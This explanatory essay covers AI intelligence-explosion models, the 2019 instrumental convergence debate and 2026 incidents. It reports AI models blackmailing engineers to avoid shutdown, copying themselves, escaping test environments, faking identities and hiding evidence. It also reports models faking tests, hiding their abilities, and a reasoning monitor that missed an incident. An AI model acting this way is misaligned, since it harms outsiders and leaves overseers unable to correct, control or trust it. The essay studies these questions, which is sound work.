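Here I is the intelligence of an AI system, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent k is the strength of the feedback, so doubling I multiplies dI/dt by 2^k. A smarter AI is a better researcher, which pushes k up, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which pushes it down.

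Suppose I starts at 1 and c is 1. For k = 2 the equation becomes dI/I² = dt, and integrating both sides gives 1 − 1/I = t, so I = 1/(1 − t). The same method solves the other two cases.

| k | Intelligence at time t | Result | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 4 at t = 2 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | about 7.4 at t = 2 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite at t = 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 |

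With k = 0.5, the AI never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With k = 1, it grows exponentially, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered. With k above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation's solution reaches infinity in a finite time. No real machine can do that, so some limit that the equation leaves out must slow the growth first, though the machine might be far beyond human level by then.

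The value of k also determines whether rivals can keep up. Suppose two firms improve their AIs separately, one starting at 1 and the other at 0.9. With k = 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks from 11% to 5% by t = 2. With k = 2, the leader reaches 100 at t = 0.99, when the follower is at about 8. Copying would narrow that gap, which is why Hanson cared so much about leaks.

The most obvious limits missing from the equation are computing power and experiments. It treats research as if it depended on intelligence alone, but AI researchers must also train models on scarce chips and wait for the results. If waiting takes half their time and AI can't shorten it, even instant thinking would only double the pace. Beyond that point, extra intelligence adds nothing, k is effectively zero, and the supply of chips limits progress. A better researcher may need fewer experiments, though. The AI Futures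 Project, the group behind AI 2027, makes a similar point about data in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to learn from less data over time and sees no reason for this improvement to stop at the human level.

Nobody has measured k well, partly because intelligence has no natural unit. If I grows exponentially, k is 1, but anyone who measures the logarithm of I over the same history will see a straight line and conclude that k is 0. Task length is one scale with real units. Anthropic's 2026 essay "When AI builds itself" reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, after an earlier trend of every seven. A k above 1 would produce shrinking doubling times like these. But companies also spent far more on chips over those years, so anyone using this equation would wrongly attribute the faster doubling to the AI's own feedback.

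Experts disagree even about one component of k, the extra progress that comes from faster researchers. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or researchers working roughly 40 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that 5 times as fast would be enough, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8. If progress rises as a power of research speed, these figures correspond to exponents of about 0.19, 0.43 and 0.33. The highest is more than twice the lowest, and none of them includes how much harder discoveries become.

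Slow progress so far doesn't rule out a high k either. With k = 2 and a starting intelligence of 0.01, the AI needs 50 units of time to reach 0.02. It reaches 1 at t = 99 and infinity at t = 100. Someone who watched only the first half would have seen almost no change. This may be why *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also warns that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

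### What happened after 2008

Neither man foresaw the kind of AI that arrived. Hanson gave much attention to emulations, copies of human brains running on computers, which nobody has built. He understood Yudkowsky to be predicting that hand-coded AI would come soon, as one suddenly superpowerful machine. Instead, companies spent enormous sums training general models on human writing.

Today's AI models are too expensive for a small team to build secretly in a basement, and the improvements in chips, software and data behind them came from a great many people. Both facts support Hanson. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand, in a post called "I Heart Cyc". Knowledge did turn out to matter as much as he thought. However, the models learned it through a fairly general method, and Yudkowsky's picture of a single system that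 can take on almost any task has held up better than Cyc has.

Several firms are also still close together. Stanford HAI (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Those counts show that there are many developers, but they don't measure how close each is to the front. Revenue is better evidence that no single firm dominates the market. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months.

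This is roughly what Hanson would have expected. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his runaway begins only when AI does most of the work of improving AI, and until then he could expect an ordinary race. Today's believers in a fast takeoff also make somewhat less dramatic claims. The AI Futures Project agrees with its critics that self-improvement won't begin at a single moment. It expects a continuous curve that becomes extremely steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

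### How much of AI research AI now does

By 2026 the feedback Yudkowsky described had at least partly begun. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model used a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI to rate how far AI had taken it over. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least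 collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The measurement has an obvious weakness, since Claude was rating itself. Even if the ratings are right, doing 26% of the work does not imply a 26% gain in speed, because the AI may have taken over the easiest tasks and people may spend the time they save on checking its output. Epoch AI itself cautions that even a complete list of research tasks would not be enough to forecast automation without tests of how well AI does each one. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is more informative than the 26% figure alone, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

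Counting code is even less reliable. Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026, but research need not have sped up eightfold. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, explains that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* identifies human review as the new bottleneck. It also describes an experiment on choosing the next step at a difficult point in research, a task that had seemed safe from automation. Claude matched a human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April.

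Staff's own estimates don't settle how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

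METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

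The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. This limit matters to anyone who expects automated research to lead straight to superintelligence. Reed (2026) rejects that step in *The Goodhart Singularity*.

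METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. Some specialists had expected a much smaller effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

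Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be among the best available evidence on k, because a single doubling of the pace is compatible with either a runaway or a plateau.

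The company's public wording had also been more reassuring than its private estimate. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that mark, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

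Hanson has kept to his view of growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply from 2023, quotes his summary of it. He expects that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition of about a decade some time in the next few centuries. Afterwards, it would double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years as now. He expects no sudden jump because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy.

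The figures from Anthropic make a date centuries away hard to defend, since in half a year AI went from leading almost none of one company's research to leading a quarter of it. They weaken Hanson's argument about size much less, because OpenAI's $40 billion is less than 0.05% of the world's annual output. But Yudkowsky's theory also allows AI's share of output to stay tiny until shortly before a takeoff, so growth statistics can't yet show which of them is right.

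## Whether AI would seek control: the 2019 exchange between LeCun, Russell and Bengio

Rapid self-improvement would be much less dangerous if the resulting AI had no reason to take control from people. In September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that it would have no such reason. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked its reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, who had recently shared the Turing Award with LeCun, questioned both sides and summarised their positions. A reader transcribed the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

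### The argument from evolution

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, the goal has to come from something other than intelligence. In animals it came from natural selection, which built a drive to survive into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others and leave more offspring, so people tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set.

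They supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species fight over females, which suggested to Zador and LeCun that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They expected real harm from AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality, and thought fear of a takeover distracted people from these harms.

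The animals are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a desire to dominate, but they don't rule out other reasons for an AI to seek control. Elliot Olds, the first commenter, gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist being shut down because it could then make no more money, and it would seek power because power would help it make more.

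### The coffee robot

Russell illustrated the point with a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables that person. The best strategy for getting the coffee then includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred and no built-in survival instinct. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation that nobody could argue away.

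LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair, and replied that he understood Russell's argument. He thought it applied only in a fantasy world where engineers who could build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it a moronic goal. He said a robot sent to fetch coffee would have no interest in surviving once it had delivered the coffee. He expected competent designers to include safeguards in a machine's objective, and a way to add more if unforeseen problems arose, and he compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes kill people. If all the safeguards failed, he argued, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine built solely to stop it would win, given similar computing power.

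Zador objected that disabling people is a poor strategy for a robot they can still punish. He added that a robot too powerful to punish would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. The force field would hurt no one, but people would still have lost control of the robot.

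Others asked why anyone would build a machine without human values. Russell said engineers do this all the time, because the "standard model" of AI is to fix an objective and build a machine that optimises it. His example was social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since a company with enormous influence had chosen the wrong objective, while LeCun saw it as a mistake being corrected in the ordinary way.

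Both were right about Facebook. People had made the mistake LeCun considered so unlikely and had then fixed it, which was possible because the software could not prevent it.

LeCun and Russell had a similar argument about corporations. LeCun said that societies have used laws for millennia to align organisations more powerful than any individual, and that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed as one. Russell replied that nobody designed fossil fuel companies to threaten humanity. They pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and, in his view, outwitted everyone else.

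LeCun then said he thought they agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objective and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objective nobody could change.

Bengio suspected that they also disagreed about how much risk is acceptable. In his summary, LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell would not. LeCun corrected other parts of the summary but not this one. If failure meant extinction, a 0.1% chance of it would amount to more than eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Bengio worried that more powerful systems would leave less time to notice and correct a mistake.

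### Why a goal gives a reason to survive

One older idea behind the dispute is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Zador and LeCun accepted something very close to it when they wrote that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set. They found this reassuring because it means that an intelligent machine need not seek power. But Bostrom concluded that a highly intelligent machine could still pursue something worthless or harmful.

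The underlying disagreement is about instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom later listed five intermediate aims that agents with very different goals would share: staying in existence, keeping one's present goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The second aim bears on LeCun's remedy. Suppose engineers plan to change a robot's goal from coffee to tea. If the robot judges the plan by its present goal, it will judge the change to be bad, because it will lead to less coffee. The theory therefore predicts that the robot will resist the correction LeCun relied on.

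A small decision problem shows how strong the incentive is. Each cup of coffee is worth 1 to the robot. Every day there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off for good before it delivers that day's cup. The robot can disable the switch at the start, which takes time worth 0.01. If its task is to deliver one cup, leaving the switch alone gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and disabling it gives 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

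If the robot's task is now to deliver a cup every day for a year, leaving the switch alone gives an expected total of 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on, or about 9 cups. Disabling the switch raises the expected total to nearly 365.

| | One cup | A cup a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| Disable it | 0.99 | 364.99 |
| Disable it, with a safeguard penalty of 0.2 | 0.79 | 364.79 |
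| Disable it, with a 30% risk that people stop the robot at once | 0.69 | 255.49 |

For the single cup, LeCun's safeguard, a penalty of 0.2 for touching the switch, makes honesty the better policy, and so does Zador's threat of retaliation. Neither is nearly enough for the year-long task, where the penalty would have to exceed about 356. Designers could set a larger penalty, but they would also have to penalise every other way of getting the same result, such as locking the door to the room with the switch. Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, made this objection when he said there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

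Russell proposed making machines uncertain about what people want, instead of giving them fixed objectives. He and colleagues had analysed such a robot in a 2017 paper, "The Off-Switch Game". Suppose a robot's only goal is to benefit its owner, and it estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to the owner and a 20% chance of being worth −2. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected benefit is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch working, and the owner uses it only when the plan is harmful, the expected benefit is 0.8, so keeping the switch serves the robot's goal better.

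This result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner pressed the switch at random half the time, leaving it in place would be worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to disable it. The robot also loses its incentive to keep the switch if it becomes certain that its plan is good. Bengio liked the approach in 2019 but thought it still needed much research.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

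In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues examined whether most goals lead to the same behaviour, which one toy problem can't show. Like Russell, they used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards.

The theorems are based on a counting argument. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is the best choice in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that in any finite model with the right symmetries, most ways of distributing the rewards likewise make it optimal to keep more options open.

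The theorems assume that the agent knows its environment and acts optimally in it, though Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the optimality requirement in 2022. They also count every order of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately and could aim for one of the 6. And "power" here means access to many outcomes, which need not come at anyone else's expense, as when a student keeps more options open by putting off the choice of a career.

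So the theorems make it harder to dismiss the coffee robot as one contrived case, but they don't establish which goals a real AI would have, or whether it would have any.

LeCun had already doubted the last point in 2019. He said that engineers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, and that it then performs its task without regard to that objective, so it cannot spontaneously depart from what it learned. Turner made the related argument in 2022 that reward in training strengthens whatever produced it, and that the trained system need not want reward. For example, a robot might learn the route from the coffee machine to the desk without caring about coffee, and such a robot would ignore its off switch.

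The objection is logically sound, but it is less reassuring for systems that do long and varied tasks. A memorised route fails when someone moves the desk, so training on such tasks favours systems that notice obstacles and get round them, and an off switch can be an obstacle. LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which is no longer true. In the 2026 incidents that Anthropic investigated, its models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

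A system can also be very persistent within one task and have no goals once the task is over, like the robot with one cup to deliver. The larger danger in the table comes from goals that last beyond a single task.

### Tests with a script

Researchers have tested AI systems for survival behaviour. Anthropic found that, in invented scenarios, Claude sometimes tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to prevent its own shutdown (Fortune, 2026). A weakness of such tests is that the setup can prompt the behaviour, as another example shows (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The experimenters had told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that it was being shut down because the company had lost interest in that aim, and explaining how it might copy itself to a new server. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton took the result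 as a sign that such systems "want to survive like we do".

The script makes that conclusion doubtful, but it also makes the test a fair imitation of Russell's problem. The experimenters gave the chatbot an overriding goal, a threat to that goal and a way to avert the threat, which the chatbot used. This is evidence that current models can reason from a goal to self-preservation, but not of how often they have such goals without a script.

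### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to disclose unscripted cases. On 21 July OpenAI reported that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. It found a fourth incident in August, then widened its search to 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. Meta also disclosed a case. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) adds a case in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Australia's public health insurer, though it apparently did not reach anyone's health records.

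Anthropic's four incidents all happened in cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits, and the model was running without the usual safeguards against misuse. The models entered real outside systems while trying to finish the exercise.

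In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it instead blamed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm).

Of the models, Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. When Anthropic restarted its run from various points with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped by itself when it realised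 that its surroundings were real, but this may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. That finding doesn't extend to other incidents. In a separate case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* says that the model created fake identities, and the headline of an accompanying video says that it hid evidence. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents used an old German wiki as a shared message board, and that some posed as its administrator for unknown reasons.

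### Harm without malice, or bad security

Pessimists saw an old prediction come true. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels writes that the Hugging Face case made a theoretical worry real. In the Romanian news article *O problemă tehnologică teoretizată cu decenii în urmă a devenit realitate*, Jucan (2026) traces the worry back to Norbert Wiener and compares it to the myth of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) likens the disclosures to cockroaches because anyone who sees one should expect more.

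Optimists attribute the incidents to careless engineering. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun tells Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blames "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and calls the incidents totally preventable. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, agrees that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents, and accuses commentators of repeating a story that makes the companies' products look powerful. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight rather than panic.

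These readings are more compatible than either side admits. LeCun describes agents that did what people asked and harmed outsiders in the process. Russell's coffee robot behaves the same way, so LeCun's description of the incidents supports the argument he rejected in 2019. But the evidence covers only the first step of that argument. In Anthropic's four cases, no model tried to make itself harder to switch off or to gain lasting power. Some of the models tried to stop the task, which a single-minded maximiser would not do. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

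The incidents also tested LeCun's safeguards. They weakened his assumption that competent people would build in safety measures, since leading companies ran capable agents in environments they wrongly believed to be closed. There is more support for correcting problems after they occur. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

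Using a second machine to monitor the first produced mixed results. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Bengio had warned LeCun in 2019 that a system trained to judge another tends to be biased.

Korman goes further than LeCun and considers the pessimists a danger. He argues that if superintelligence means an AI that can get past any security control, then it is uncontrollable by definition, and people who believe in it will neglect security and work only on shaping the AI's goals. He is right that a definition can't show that such a machine is possible. But pessimists need only the much weaker claim that some future AI will get past the controls companies actually maintain, and in 2026 several models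 already did. His advice to take security seriously is good in either case.

### Where the three stand now

LeCun, who has left Meta to found AMI Labs, has changed his views least. He disputed the danger in a public debate in Toronto in 2023, and in October 2026 he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He thinks people in AI safety usually have an agenda, and he calls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded".

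Russell has become more alarmed, though his diagnosis is the same. In NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*, from February, he says that we seem to be losing control today. In a podcast that Gardels quotes, he describes an earlier threshold that is much harder to notice, when the time left before we lose control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the problem. Most people he talks to think it has passed. He still believes that people might flourish alongside such systems if designers build in safety from the start.

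Russell doesn't think perfect alignment is the solution. In October, OpenAI abandoned a model after tests found it deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the same interview, says he regrets introducing the term "alignment" for AI goals in 2014. He says it led people to think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he calls unattainable. He took the same position in the 2019 thread, where he said there was no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine.

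Bengio's view has changed the most. In 2019 he said he was "not afraid of research challenges" and agreed with LeCun that the real concerns were quite different from the Terminator. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports that he warned that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within ten years. Early signs of deception and cheating in AI models seem to have strengthened his view. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

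Bengio's proposed solution builds on Zador and LeCun's point that intelligence doesn't supply goals. If it doesn't, developers could build an intelligent system that has none. Bengio proposes a core model that only makes honest predictions about the world, and that could check the actions of more powerful agents. Critics doubt that it would work well in practice or arrive before the agents it is supposed to check. The large companies have mostly built agents instead because, as Bengio put it, "That's where they can make the fast buck."

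## Whether AI can be given safe goals: "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its critics

Most AI companies are building agents that pursue goals, so the agents' safety depends on what those goals are. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares runs it. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI likewise argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods.

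"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" makes an argument in four steps. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them in detail. Training produces goals that only resemble the ones developers intended. A system with such goals behaves well while it depends on people, and stops once it doesn't. By then it is too powerful to correct, so developers must get its goals right on the first attempt.

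Several of the critics work on AI safety, and they dispute the authors' confidence more than the danger itself. For example, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely.

### Grown, not designed

A language model is a very long list of numbers. To train it, a program gives it some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and works out for each number whether a slightly higher or lower value would have given a better prediction. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly in those directions and repeats this an enormous number of times. This method is called gradient descent.

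Engineers write the program that nudges an AI's numbers, and anyone with the right training can read it, but nobody writes the numbers themselves. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to explain a common misunderstanding. An engineer who hears that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI may object, thinking it means that nobody knows how to train one. Engineers know many tricks for growing more capable models, but they rarely look at the numbers.

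The cognitive scientist Sean Trott examines the slogan in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*. He accepts that these systems are hard to understand, but says they are also products of human research, engineering and product design. Developers choose the text, the exercises and the scoring. Farmers had similar choices when they bred wheat, and they produced reliable crops for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. So the first step of the argument is sound, but developers may still be able to get what they want. They have to judge their success by how the system behaves, because they can't read its goals from its design.

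### Goals that only resemble the intended ones

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the second step with squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, not because it expects winter, and squirrels with that urge survived more winters. Planning ahead would have required a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and the urge could evolve much more easily. In a footnote to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, they add that beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that engineers have silenced.

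The human taste for sugar arose in the same way. For our ancestors, sweet food was usually nutritious, so liking sweetness was a good substitute for understanding nutrition. Then people learned to manufacture food, and the tastiest things they could make were bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even love and friendship, which they value highly, are by-products of a process that selected only for passing on genes. They fear that training will similarly lead an AI to want things that people find pointless, and that it will pursue them at people's expense.

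Their example from AI is flattery. Developers wanted helpful chatbots and trained them partly on users' approval. But the training data fit two goals equally well, helping the user and getting the user to say the chatbot helped. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots learned something closer to the second. The difference is small in most conversations but dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality and the chatbot agrees with every delusion.

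The researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution is a poor model for AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that animals go through billions of steps of learning in their lifetimes, and that everything they learn disappears when they die. Natural selection only slightly changes which traits the next generation starts with, so it shapes behaviour indirectly, through genes that set up a brain that then learns for itself. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the whole system directly, according to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. On this view, AI training is better compared to how one person acquires values while growing up.

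That comparison is more hopeful, but it too is incomplete. A baby is born with hunger, attachment and other evolved drives that influence what it learns from its parents. A language model starts without these drives, and nobody knows how much of human morality depends on them.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding instead of natural selection. Natural selection did not act on whether people cared about their genes, but a dog breeder looks at each litter and keeps the friendly puppies, and dogs did become friendly. Breeders also produced pugs that can hardly breathe, because they selected for flat faces and paid too little attention to breathing. If AI training works like this, developers will mostly get the traits they check for, but some of the traits they don't check for will turn out badly.

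Yudkowsky and Soares answer in advance that any way of growing a superintelligence will run into complications of some kind, even without a parallel in biology. This may be true, but their argument then loses most of its support from the comparison with evolution. Evolution shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants others, but a single case can't show that this nearly always happens. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* allows that such a broad analogy may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but rightly argues that researchers now have direct evidence of how trained AIs behave in new situations, which is more useful than the analogy even if its quality is poor.

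Optimists also point out that language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can play a friendly assistant without being kind, just as it can play a sea captain without being one. They add that knowing what is right is different from doing it. Chatbots will explain that encouraging a user's psychosis is harmful, but some still do it hours into a conversation.

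The second reply is stronger than the first. A model usually plays a sea captain because a user asked it to, which leaves its numbers unchanged. Training a model to be friendly changes those numbers, so its friendliness might be more than a performance. But the chatbots that encouraged delusions had been through this training too, which shows that a model can learn human values well enough to describe them and still not act on them reliably.

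Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general reason for expecting bad goals. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they imagine someone who predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone can invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless powerful forces push toward it. They think a future that is good for people is just as specific. But a house is also a specific arrangement of bricks, and houses are common because builders aim for them. Developers are aiming for safe AI, so the risk depends on how well they can aim, which can't be learned by counting possible futures.

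### Good behaviour under test

Today's AI systems are helpful to most people most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts this as well as the optimists' theory does. They compare AI systems to early humans, who were good at passing on their genes. Birth rates fell only after people had invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at how a system behaves in unusual situations to find out what it really pursues.

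They list many such cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking the tests. One user said that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in a way that was harder to spot. An early version of its successor, Claude Opus 4, hid its abilities and left itself secret notes. Anthropic said that the released version behaved roughly like other companies' models. Critics can therefore cite the Opus 4 case as testing that worked, because Anthropic found the problem and greatly reduced it before release.

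That defence depends on whether tests can distinguish a safe model from one that only aims to pass them. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). A model that aims to please the grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training, behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate the two, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader and the developers disagreed.

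The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

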